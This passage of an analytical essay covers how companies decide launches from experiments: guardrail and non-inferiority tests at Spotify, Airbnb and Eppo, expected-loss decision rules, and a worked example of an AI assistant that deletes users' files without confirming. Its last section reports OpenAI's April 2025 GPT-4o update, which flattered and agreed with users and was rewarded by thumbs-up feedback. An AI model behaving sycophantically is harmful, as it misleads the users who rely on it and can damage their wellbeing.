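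This is a good argument for measuring. The assistant's original test would almost certainly have detected a fivefold rise in harm, and without it the company might have launched such a change unknowingly. But using the inferiority test to decide on a launch allows the error that the non-inferiority test was meant to prevent. With 10 and 16 harmed users and no margin, the software would label the metric "Has not deteriorated". It would then recommend a launch if users also completed significantly more tasks and nothing else went wrong. With a margin of 1.25, it would label the same data "Possibly inferior" and recommend holding back.

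Spotify's training material distinguishes between finding no evidence of harm and having evidence of safety, but not consistently. According to *Lesson 1*, an inferiority test can "never establish evidence that the change is safe to launch", yet the same lesson has teams conclude from such a test that the change is safe. *Lesson 6* calls the label "Has not deteriorated" an absence of evidence, but also tells learners that "the guardrail is holding". In one exercise, learners reduce the sample to 200 users, and the result is labelled "Has not deteriorated" because the interval is so wide.

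Correcting for multiple tests weakens the inferiority tests further, because each metric a team adds makes the tests on all the others less sensitive. In the simulations, 14 tests shared a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, so each had a significance level of about 0.36 per cent. At that level, the assistant's original test would detect a doubling of harm about 18 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent.

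Even with plenty of data, the inferiority test alone is much more permissive than the two tests together. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg simulated a guardrail that had worsened by exactly its margin, in an experiment with 80 per cent power and 100 inferiority tests run during it. Those tests failed to detect the worsening 27 per cent of the time. When the change also had to pass the non-inferiority test, it passed both about 5 per cent of the time.

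In their music example, crashes are the most direct measure of harm, but they get only the inferiority test. The authors concede that non-inferiority tests would set a higher standard, and call their use of inferiority tests "pragmatic". Spotify also adds certain critical business metrics to every experiment and tests them only for inferiority, so that experimenters have nothing to configure.

Compared with having no guardrail, the test helps a team that would have launched anyway, but a team that was nervous about deleted folders might launch because of a reassuring label.

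### What Spotify has published about its results

In September 2025, Spotify's *Beyond Winning* reported that 64 per cent of the company's product experiments produced "learning", ranging from 16 to 76 per cent across teams. An experiment counts as learning if it was valid and found an improvement or a regression, or if it was valid and found neither despite having enough statistical power. The other 36 per cent had a faulty set-up, ended early or collected too little data.

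Spotify counts a neutral experiment as no learning if even one metric lacks power. But an experiment that finds an improvement counts as a success as long as no metric shows signs of a regression, and Spotify mentions no power requirement for it. So the power requirement applies to neutral experiments, which mostly don't lead to a launch. In the two parts of the company that run about 80 per cent of experiments, about 12 per cent of those experiments found an improvement.

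Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, reports that Spotify rolls back 42 per cent of experiments after guardrails detect regressions. But Rydberg later includes in the figure features that didn't improve their target metric, and Spotify's glossary defines it the same way, so the 42 per cent is not a count of harmful features.

A rollback rate of 30 to 40 per cent doesn't by itself establish that a company is catching real problems, although Rydberg (2026) tells other companies in *The Real ROI of Experimentation* that it means they are. In the 2024 simulations, which used ten independent success and guardrail metrics, a change with no effect showed at least one significant deterioration 40 per cent of the time without correction for multiple tests. With Spotify's corrections, the figure was 3.5 per cent. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain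 much of Spotify's own rollback rate if its teams apply the corrections, but they could explain most of another company's.

The learning rate has also become harder to interpret. *What experiments actually teach you* (Rydberg, 2026) still puts it at 64 per cent, but says that deciding what counts as learning is now "a judgment call, not a statistical test". Neither the learning rate nor the rollback rate measures how many harmful changes Spotify launched because its tests were too small to detect the harm.

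Teams don't have to follow the software's recommendation. Under the 2024 rule, a significant regression on a guardrail blocks a launch even if the success metric improved. Rydberg considers that situation a judgement call and recommends investigating how large the regression is and whether it lasts.

### Guardrails at Airbnb and Eppo

Airbnb uses three guardrails to stop one team from improving its own metrics at another's expense. According to InfoQ (2021), the first checks whether a metric has fallen past an escalation threshold. The second checks the experiment's power, and the third looks for a statistically significant decline. The power check is important because a threshold on the estimate alone would be a weak safeguard. If a change's true harm were exactly at the threshold, the estimate would exceed it only about half the time.

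Eppo, which sells experimentation software, used to call a metric a guardrail if the software added it to every experiment. In September 2024, Eppo's *Non-inferiority testing with Guardrail Cutoffs* announced guardrails with a downside limit. According to Eppo's *Guardrail cutoffs*, the software marks a significant decline in red. If there is no significant decline but the confidence interval extends past the limit, the software shows a yellow warning and advises the team to consider not launching.

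The table applies each rule to the assistant's original result, a ratio of 1.6 with an interval from 0.73 to 3.5.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Spotify, with a margin of 1.25 | "Possibly inferior", so hold back |
| Spotify, without a margin | "Has not deteriorated", so launch if the other conditions hold |
| Eppo, with a limit of 25 per cent | Yellow warning, so consider not launching |
| Airbnb, with a threshold of 25 per cent | Estimate is past the threshold, so escalate |

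Of these, only Spotify's version without a margin treats the result as good news.

### How companies choose margins

Nettiksimmons recommends setting the margin at the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and always below the gain that the current version brought. Suppose the company originally introduced confirmations because they cut serious unwanted actions from 3 to 2 per 10,000 users. A margin of 1.5 would then let it lose the whole gain and still call the new assistant non-inferior. Nettiksimmons also quotes a test from European drug guidelines, in which the company imagines an interval that lies entirely between no effect and the margin, say from 1.05 to 1.20. If it would be unhappy to launch on that result, its margin is too wide.

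In practice, teams also consider how much data they have. Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* recommends a margin small enough to reflect what the team would really tolerate, but large enough for the available sample to confirm. These requirements conflict for the assistant, because the company might tolerate only 1.25, while a test on its 100,000 users can confirm only a margin of about 3.5. If the company chooses 3.5, the margin reflects the size of the test and has little to do with how many lost folders are acceptable.

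Schultzberg accepts large margins as a starting point, but admits that an unreasonably large one leaves the team with little more than an inferiority test. In an example from Eppo's *Running Non-inferiority Tests*, the interval for the effect on revenue extends down to a 4.4 per cent loss, so the change passes if the margin is a 5 per cent loss but fails if it is 3 per cent. Eppo describes the passing result as a declaration that the change "caused no harm", although the data are compatible with losing 4 per cent of revenue.

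A margin can be far looser than it looks, depending on its units. Spotify gives the example of a 1 per cent margin on an app's crash rate, meaning one percentage point. If 0.5 per cent of users have a crash, that margin allows the rate to triple. For the assistant, the same margin would allow serious unwanted actions to rise from 2 to 102 per 10,000 users.

A team can also avoid the problem by leaving a guardrail out. Each added guardrail raises the power needed on all the others, so going from four guardrails to nine would increase the assistant's test from about 5.5 million users to 6.5 million. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg report that experimenters hesitate to include guardrails that need large samples. If the team still looks at the omitted metric before deciding, it is using the metric without controlling the risk of error.

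Spotify limits this freedom by setting margins and required guardrails for a whole product area. On its mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in 2025, a team can't skip a required metric or loosen its margin after seeing the results. However, the company can still set a shared margin that is too loose. A shared margin also doesn't depend on how much a particular change helps users, so the assistant would face the same limit on deleted folders whether it saved each user a few seconds a week or several hours.

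## Launch rules based on expected loss

A margin like Spotify's limits how much harm a change may do, regardless of how much good it does. Instead of margins or significance tests, some economists and statisticians would have the company estimate what the change is worth, put a price on each harm, and launch if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss. The idea comes from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed between 1939 and 1950. Under such a rule, a team can't launch a change just because its harm was non-significant. However, the company has to choose the prices and a prior, and for the AI assistant the choice of prior alone can reverse the decision.

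### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose a launch would reach $n$ users, the change is worth $b$ to each of them, and each serious harm costs $c$. Let $X$ be the number of extra harms that the change would cause. Nobody knows $X$, but the company can give each possible value a probability in the light of the test and take the average, $E[X]$. If holding back costs nothing and gains nothing, the company should launch when

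$$n\,b > c\,E[X]$$

Dividing both sides by $c$ gives a break-even number of harms, $nb/c$. The company launches if it expects fewer extra harms than that.

A simpler rule applies when each kind of mistake has a single fixed cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the change is harmful. Suppose that wrongly launching costs $K$ times as much as wrongly holding back. Then launching has an expected loss of $pK$ and holding back has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the company should launch only if

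$$pK < 1-p, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{1}{K+1}$$

If wrongly launching causes 20 times the loss of wrongly not launching, then launching has the lower expected loss only when the probability of harm is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives a threshold of the same kind for a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively.

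The threshold applies to the probability that the change is harmful, which a p-value does not give, even though it looks like the 5 per cent significance level. To get that probability from the assistant's test, the company needs a prior. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every value of the log risk ratio as equally likely before the test. The posterior is then a bell curve centred on the estimate, 0.470, with the standard error of 0.403 as its standard deviation. Zero lies 1.17 standard deviations below the centre, so under this prior there is about an 88 per cent probability that harm rose, although the team reported the result as "no significant increase in harm".

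That is far from good enough for a threshold of 1 in 21. But the threshold is flawed too, because it counts a 1 per cent rise in harm as heavily as a tripling. With 10 harmed users in the control arm and a flat prior, the company could launch the assistant only if the treatment arm had 3 or fewer, so it would be requiring proof that the assistant was safer without confirmations. The first rule is better when the size of the harm can vary this much.

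### The assistant with prices attached

Suppose that removing confirmations is worth $0.30 to each user over a period as long as the test, and that each serious unwanted action costs $5,000. For 50,000 users, the benefit is $15,000, so the company breaks even at 3 extra harms. If, for simplicity, we treat the number of harms with the old assistant as fixed at 10, the company should launch if the expected risk ratio is below 1.3.

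A flat prior takes no account of what the company knows about similar changes. Most changes to a product probably have small effects on accidents, so a natural choice is a bell curve for the log risk ratio, centred on zero with a standard deviation $\tau$. The posterior is a compromise between this prior and the test. The weight on the test is

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

where $SE^2 = 1/16+1/10 = 0.1625$. The posterior has mean $0.470\,w$ and variance $0.1625\,w$. To turn it into an expected risk ratio, the analyst adds half the variance before taking the exponential, because large ratios pull the average up more than small ones pull it down:

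$$E[RR]=e^{\,0.470w+0.1625w/2}$$

With $\tau=0.2$, the weight on the test is 0.198. The posterior mean is 0.093 and half the variance is 0.016, so the expected ratio is $e^{0.109}=1.12$ and the company expects about 1.2 extra harms. With $\tau=0.5$, the weight is 0.606 and the expected ratio is $e^{0.334}=1.40$, or about 4.0 extra harms.

| Prior on the log risk ratio | Probability that harm rose | Expected extra harms per 50,000 users | Expected gain or loss | Decision |
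|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.2 | 70% | 1.2 | gain of $9,200 | Launch |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 82% | 4.0 | loss of $4,800 | Hold back |
| Flat | 88% | 7.4 | loss of $21,800 | Hold back |

Every row has the same data, benefit and price. In the first row, the company launches even though it thinks harm probably rose, because it expects the rise to be small and the benefit to outweigh it.

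The narrow prior is a strong assumption, because it implies that only about one change in 3,800 doubles the rate of serious accidents. The wider one implies about one in 12. The launch decision switches at a standard deviation of about 0.38, which corresponds to one in 28. Two managers who disagree about launching the assistant can therefore argue about how often changes of this kind double the accident rate.

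Centring the prior on zero means assuming that removing a safety check is no more likely to increase accidents than to reduce them, which is doubtful for this change. Suppose the confirmations had originally cut serious unwanted actions from 3 to 2 per 10,000 users. A prior centred on a ratio of 1.5, even with the narrow standard deviation of 0.2, gives about 5.4 extra harms, so the company should hold back.

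An expected-loss rule isn't automatically more cautious than a significance test. With 10 harmed users in the control arm, the usual inferiority test blocks the launch if the treatment arm has 22 or more. The expected-loss rule blocks it at 15 or more with the wider zero-centred prior, but only at 30 or more with the narrow one.

### The weights behind a 5 per cent test

A significance test also weighs one mistake against another, but the person using it never chooses the weights. Economists have worked out these weights by starting from regret, which is the loss from a decision compared with the best decision someone who knew the truth could make.

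Drug regulators typically approve a new treatment only if it is significantly better than the old one. A one-sided 5 per cent test suits a regulator who thinks all wrongful approvals are equally bad, all wrongful rejections are equally bad, and the first mistake is 19 times as bad as the second. But an almost harmless mistake should count for less than a terrible one. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, let the harm from each mistake grow with the size of the effect. A 5 per cent test then implies putting 102 times as much weight on wrongful approvals as on wrongful rejections, and a 1 per cent test 970 times as much, according to the summary in Tetenov (2014), *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*. A regulator who thought wrongful approvals were three times as bad would use a 34 per cent test.

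In a company's inferiority test, the weights point the other way, because the mistake that the test keeps rare is wrongly blocking a launch. The assistant's two-sided test leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of blocking a harmless change, and the same method gives the implied weight:

1. A missed harm is costliest on average when the true harm is about 1.65 standard errors. The test misses it 62 per cent of the time, so the expected regret is about 1.03 standard errors.
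2. A wrongful block is costliest on average when the change reduces harm by about 0.38 standard errors. The test blocks such a change about 1 per cent of the time, so the expected regret is about 0.0037 standard errors.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 280.

A company that relies on this test acts as if the harm a launch prevents mattered 280 times as much as the harm a launch causes, a ratio that seems hard to defend.

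Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued for two decades that researchers should stop using hypothesis tests to choose treatments. Manski (2019), in *Treatment Choice With Trial Data*, proposes using statistical decision theory instead. The 2026 paper on clinical research repeats the main complaints: the theory of testing gives no reason to accept a 5 per cent risk of one error and a 10 to 20 per cent risk of the other, tests don't account for how much patients lose from each error, and they work poorly with more than two options.

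The priced example supports the first two complaints. If dropping the confirmations doubles the harm, launching costs $50,000 in accidents for a benefit of $15,000, so the regret is $35,000. Under the inferiority test, that mistake happens 57 per cent of the time, for an average loss of about $20,000. If the change is harmless, blocking it forgoes the $15,000 benefit, but this happens only 2.5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of $375.

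*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) describes three other ways to decide. A Bayesian averages over a prior, as in the table above. A maximin decision maker picks the option with the best worst-case outcome. A minimax-regret decision maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which requires no prior.

Maximin is useless for most launches because any new product could in principle be terrible, so the rule always keeps the old one. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) confirms that this happens regardless of the data. Minimax regret is more practical. In common trial designs, it comes close to choosing the option that did better. For the assistant, the 6 extra harms in the test would cost $30,000 against a benefit of $15,000, so the company would not launch it.

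In a test as large as the assistant's, a harmless change would launch about 72 per cent of the time under this last rule, and one that doubled the harm would launch about 13 per cent of the time. Under the inferiority test, the figures are 97.5 and 57 per cent, and under the non-inferiority test with a margin of 2, they are 34 and 2.5 per cent. But the rule depends only on the estimate, so it gives the same decision for a split of 16 to 10 as for one of 1,600 to 1,000. It would also allow a launch after a tiny test in which one user was harmed in each arm.

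*Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) defends significance testing against Manski, arguing that expected-utility theory isn't necessarily better and that scientists should choose for themselves. It also cites Wonnacott's 1986 proposal to keep the significance test but choose its threshold based on the losses from each type of error. That is a reasonable compromise, and drug researchers have worked out what it would mean for particular diseases.

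### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

A dying patient with no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that turns out not to work, while someone with a mild illness loses more from side effects and less from missing out on a drug that works. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated how much the significance threshold should vary to reflect these differences. They put the best threshold at 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the standard one-sided level of 2.5 per cent, and at 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

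An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, explains the method. The cost of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease, on a scale where death counts as 1. They estimated it from American data as

$$\text{severity}=\frac{\text{deaths}+\text{years lived with disability}}{\text{deaths}+\text{people with the disease}}$$

This gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. The loss from approving a useless drug is the harm from its side effects, which they set at 0.07 for every drug. They then assumed each drug had an even chance of working, and chose the trial size and threshold that minimised the expected loss, including losses to patients in the trial and from delay.

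For diabetes, the 2015 version gives a threshold of 1.32 per cent, which is stricter than usual. That fits the FDA's view that diabetes patients could wait for better evidence because they had other drugs. However, the calculation concerns whether a drug works, while the FDA's 2008 rule concerned heart risk.

The exact percentages depend on rough inputs. A cancer drug and a diabetes pill don't have equally bad side effects, and few classes of drug have exactly even odds of working. The broader conclusion depends less on these inputs. If the harms from the two errors differ this much, a single threshold can't be right for every disease.

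The same goes for a company with one launch rule for every feature. If removing the confirmations were worth $0.80 to each user instead of $0.30, the break-even number would rise from 3 extra harms to 8. The company would then launch under all three zero-centred and flat priors in the table. If the benefit were $0.10, it would not launch under any of them.

### How much testing is worth paying for

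The usual formula for the size of a test ignores how many people the decision will affect. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, start from profit. A marketer has $N$ customers, tries two versions on $n$ customers each, and gives the better-performing version to everyone else. A larger test makes the final choice more reliable, but it also gives more people the worse version and leaves fewer to benefit from the choice. If the two versions have the same prior, profit is highest when

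$$n=\frac{\sqrt{r\,(4N+9r)}-3r}{4}, \qquad r=\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of individual customers' responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the prior for each version's average.

Feit and Berman estimated the prior for web pages from 2,101 past tests. For a site expecting 100,000 visitors, the formula gives 2,284 visitors per version, while a standard test to detect a 2 per cent improvement needs 18,468. The smaller test picks the worse page 10.0 per cent of the time, and the larger one 3.6 per cent. The smaller test still produces 476 more clicks in total, because most of its mistakes involve pages that are almost equally good.

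The result reverses for rare harms, which call for large tests. Suppose the two assistants differ only in their accident rates, ten million people will get the chosen one, and the log risk ratio has the wider prior. Then $s/\sigma$ is about 200 and the formula gives roughly 290,000 users per arm, nearly six times as many as the company tested. The true figure is probably higher, since Feit and Berman warn that the formula gives too small a sample when rates are below 5 per cent. The test must be large because a wrong decision would affect many people and each user's data provides little information about rare events.

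In medicine too, the sample size needed to make a decision can differ from the sample size needed for significance. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* examines what would have happened if a completed trial of a treatment that saved money and improved health had enrolled fewer patients. The primary result would have been less likely to reach significance, but the economic case for adopting the treatment would hardly have changed.

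After a test, the company can also calculate whether another one is worthwhile. The value of a further test is the expected result of the best decision after it minus the expected result of the best decision now, so a test that can't change the decision has no value, however precise it is.

With the wider zero-centred prior, the company should hold back the launch to ten million users, because it expects launching to lose about $970,000 over a period as long as the test. But there is a 47 per cent chance that the assistant is good enough to launch. If the company repeats the test at its original size, there is about a 39 per cent chance that the combined data will reverse the decision, in which case the average expected gain from launching is about $1.55 million a period. The repeat is therefore worth about $600,000 for each period that the assistant would be in use. It would cause about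 $5,000 of expected net harm to the 50,000 people who try the new version, and the company would also have to pay for running the test. A test four times as large would be worth about $970,000 a period, and knowing the assistant's true effect would be worth about $1.24 million.

With the narrow prior, the company expects to gain $1.85 million by launching at once. A repeat test has only about a 1 per cent chance of changing the decision and is worth about $3,400 a period, too little to justify waiting. The prior again determines the decision, so a manager who is sure that the assistant is fairly safe will see no reason to check.

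*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) describes a stopping rule that Stucchio proposed in 2015. Testing continues until the expected loss from the better of the two choices falls below a tolerance the team has set. For the assistant, that loss is about 12 cents per user with the wider prior and 2 cents with the narrow one. With a tolerance of 5 cents, the company with the wider prior would keep testing, and the one with the narrow prior would stop and launch.

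### Meta's rule for neutral launches

In October 2026, Alcain, Kang and four colleagues at Meta proposed an expected-loss rule in *Neutral Is Not Free* for changes that aren't meant to improve any metric, such as moving to a new code library. They report that most testing platforms let such a change through if its confidence interval includes zero, and object that this practice is most permissive when data are scarce.

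Their alternative averages only the bad outcomes. If the metric is one where higher is better, with an estimated change $m$ and standard error $s$, a flat prior gives

$$\text{expected loss}=s\,\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)-m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area to the left of a point. This equals the probability of a loss multiplied by its average size if there is one. An analyst can work it out from the estimate and confidence interval that the platform already reports. The company blocks the launch if the result is above one limit, sends it for review if it is between that limit and a lower one, and otherwise launches.

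If the estimated change is exactly zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. Alcain and colleagues tried limits of 1 per cent for blocking a launch and 0.3 per cent for review. Under those limits, a change with a zero estimate and a standard error of 0.5 per cent launches, because its expected loss is 0.2 per cent. If the standard error is 3 per cent, the expected loss rises to 1.2 per cent, so the company blocks the launch and the team has to collect more data.

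This happens because the rule ignores possible gains. If the company averaged gains and losses, an estimate of zero would give an average of zero, however noisy the test was. Counting only losses puts the burden of proof on the team, as a non-inferiority test does, and both methods can block harmless changes. With a standard error of 3 per cent, the rule blocks about 56 per cent of changes that have no effect.

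Alcain and colleagues compared the rule with an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 launches and three blocks. The 1 per cent limit reproduced all 17 decisions. When the researchers set the limit for each experiment using only the other 16, the rule still matched all 14 launches but only two of the three blocks. The sample is small, and matching the committee's decisions doesn't show that those decisions were right. A simpler rule, blocking any change with more than an 80 per cent probability of a loss, did equally well because the tests were all about equally precise. The assistant had an 88 per cent probability of a loss, so it would have failed that rule too.

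### Who chooses the prior

The obvious objection to using expected loss is that a team that wants to launch can choose a prior that allows it. A significance test at least gives everyone the same answer from the same data. The assistant's team could propose a standard deviation of 0.2, call it a reasonable view of past changes, and get its launch. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls choosing assumptions to reach a predetermined conclusion "conflating science and advocacy".

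One response to the concern that priors are subjective is to base them on past records. The FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian drug trials describes the prior as information from before the study. The statisticians quoted in *Considering some anti Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) prefer that description to "subjective belief". Alcain and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from a platform's earlier neutral launches and having a central board set the limits. A company can also use past tests to evaluate a whole launch rule. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix estimated the total returns that different launch rules would have produced across 123 past tests, and adopted a new decision metric as a result.

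Records of past tests work well for clicks and viewing, but they are a much poorer guide to rare harms because those tests had too few accidents to show how much changes usually affect them. A record made up mostly of minor changes, such as new button colours, would also give a reassuringly narrow prior that has little relevance to letting an assistant delete files unasked. If people can't agree on a prior, the company can calculate the decision under several. For the assistant, the decision changes within the range of plausible priors, which is a good reason to run another test before launching.

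Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, gives a different argument, which partly supports the significance test. Companies know more about their own products than a regulator does, and they profit from approval even if a product is bad. A regulator who approves whatever looks slightly better will therefore attract bad products whose makers hope for a lucky trial. To deter them, the chance of approving a useless product has to be lower than the cost of a trial divided by the profit from approval. Tetenov estimates that ratio at 14.9 per cent for a representative drug, with trial costs of $119.2 million and profits of about $802 million, and at 2.7 per cent for a drug in the top tenth by sales.

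Software tests take far less work relative to the reward. If a test takes a team one week and a launch brings it credit for a year's work, the limit is about 2 per cent. But this argument supports only tests that put the burden of proof on the proposer. The assistant's inferiority test would probably pass a change that doubled the harm, so it would deter hardly anyone.

Critics have also objected that one person's outcome can change the decision under such rules. With the wider prior, the company launches if the treatment arm has 14 harmed users and holds back if it has 15. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) criticises rules based on average regret for this sensitivity to chance. It proposes penalising large regrets more heavily, which leads to giving the new treatment to a fraction of people that depends on the strength of the evidence. For a software company, that would mean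 a partial release. When the two sides of the sum are nearly equal, though, the company expects to lose little by choosing either option.

### Harms that are hard to price or fall on others

A deleted folder has no market price, and its loss can mean anything from an afternoon's work to the only copy of a thesis. The company can still decide without an exact figure. With a benefit of $0.30 per user, launching is worthwhile if each harm costs less than about $13,000 under the narrow prior, $3,800 under the wider one and $2,000 under the flat one. Managers who agree on the wider prior and think that a typical loss costs at least $5,000 can therefore decide against launching, even if they disagree about the exact cost.

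A larger risk is that the company counts only its own losses. Suppose a user who loses a folder cancels a subscription worth $100 to the company. The break-even number is then 150 extra harms per 50,000 users, so the company would launch even if accidents rose fifteenfold. If the assistant mistakenly sends a private message to someone who isn't a customer, the company may lose nothing. Virginia's officials made a similar omission when they counted the time drivers would save but not the cost of injuries.

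Even when gains and losses are valued honestly, their sum doesn't show who gains and who loses. A launch breaks even if 50,000 people each gain 30 cents and three people each lose $5,000. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that decisions like these can set small benefits for many against "devastating consequences for an unfortunate few". They also point out that a dying patient and a drug company's shareholders would weigh the risk of side effects very differently.

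A company can test the price it puts on a harm by asking whether it would pay that amount to the people harmed. If it offered $5,000 to everyone whose files the assistant wrongly deleted, the expected loss would become its actual budget for compensating them. If users thought $5,000 insulting, the price would be too low. Some harms have no acceptable price, and a fixed limit makes more sense for those. Alcain and colleagues likewise suggest that a company with several metrics should either agree on conversion rates between them or, if the metrics are non-negotiable, judge the launch by the worst one.

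### Catastrophes that dominate the sum

The calculation for the assistant covered only isolated accidents. Suppose there is also a small chance that a flaw makes the assistant wipe the files of millions of users on the same day, at a cost of $10 billion. Under the narrow prior, launching was worth $1.85 million. A 1 in 5,400 chance of this catastrophe would cancel that out. The launch decision would then depend almost entirely on whether the true probability was nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

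The A/B test provides some evidence about ordinary accidents, and it practically rules out a tenfold rise in them. But it provides very little about a flaw that strikes everyone at once, because all 50,000 users had the same software in the same few weeks and so amount to little more than one observation. Alcain and colleagues caution that expected loss is more sensitive to the assumed chance of extreme outcomes than the probability of a loss is. Nobody can check that assumed chance, so a team could get almost any answer by adjusting it.

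Leaving the catastrophe out of the calculation amounts to setting its probability at zero, and applying maximin would forbid every launch. Reducing the possible loss is more useful. If the assistant kept deleted files for 30 days and could act on only a limited number of accounts per hour, the worst case might cost $100 million instead of $10 billion. The break-even probability would then be about 1 in 54, and engineers can probably establish that a flaw is less likely than that by inspecting the system and trying to break it.

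## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Every launch rule described so far works only if someone measures the harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and agreed with them even when this was bad for them, a fault AI researchers call sycophancy. The update had done well in an A/B test and in most of OpenAI's other checks, but none of these measured sycophancy. Some of the company's own testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after it had reached all users.

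### How OpenAI reviewed the update

The fullest account of the decision is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch. The update was a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model at the time. OpenAI trains such a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to produce more of what scores well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

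The new version then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced staff in long hands-on use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
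| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested for deception and for made-up facts, but mostly to follow its progress over time.

OpenAI had to decide whether to act on the favourable numbers or the testers' unease, and it chose the numbers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an older version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

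### Three meanings of "the metrics looked fine"

A team can truthfully say that its metrics showed no harm in three very different situations.

| Situation | Example | What the clean result is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The team measured the harm with enough data | Saxagliptin and heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, with 1,222 events | Strong evidence that any increase is small |
| The team measured the harm with too little data | The AI assistant that stopped asking, with 26 harmed users | Weak evidence, since harm could still have tripled |
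| The team did not measure the harm | Sycophancy in the April update | No evidence of safety |

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company writes that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy". It also says its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how sycophantic the model was. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its launch process.

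The distinction matters because the remedies differ. When a harm metric has too few events, the company needs more users or more time. More users would not have helped here. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Testing the update on all of them with the same metrics would have shown very precisely how much people liked it, but not whether it harmed them.

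Flattery can appear in a large share of conversations, unlike a rare harm such as a deleted folder, so a small test would have been enough to detect an increase if someone had counted sycophantic replies. Suppose that 5 per cent of the old model's replies were sycophantic and 10 per cent of the new one's. OpenAI would have needed to grade only about 430 replies from each model to have 80 per cent power to detect that difference.

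The favourable results may even have been evidence that the update was sycophantic. OpenAI concedes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Suppose a sycophantic update has an 80 per cent chance of doing well in an A/B test on user approval, and an equally capable update without the flattery has a 50 per cent chance. A good result then multiplies the odds that the update is sycophantic by 1.6. The thumbs-up clicks were also a poor independent check, since OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of click.

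The test might have exposed an update that annoyed nearly everyone from the start, since some users dislike flattery and could have pressed the thumbs-down button. It was much less likely to expose flattery that people enjoyed. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### What the New York Times reported

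*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

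That detail makes the choice of metrics look worse. If a chatbot's flattery makes people return more often, the harm shows up as a success. Choosing among several candidates on this basis also favours the one that flatters most effectively.

Higher return rates could mean that the update was more useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson explained the company's interest in them. But OpenAI already had some reason for caution. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study could not establish whether heavy use caused these outcomes, as unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the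 company thought the study too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea then lapsed for months. Those objections may have been fair, but they did not show that long sessions were safe.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. In the Times account, a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH "off" because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If the Times is right, OpenAI overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

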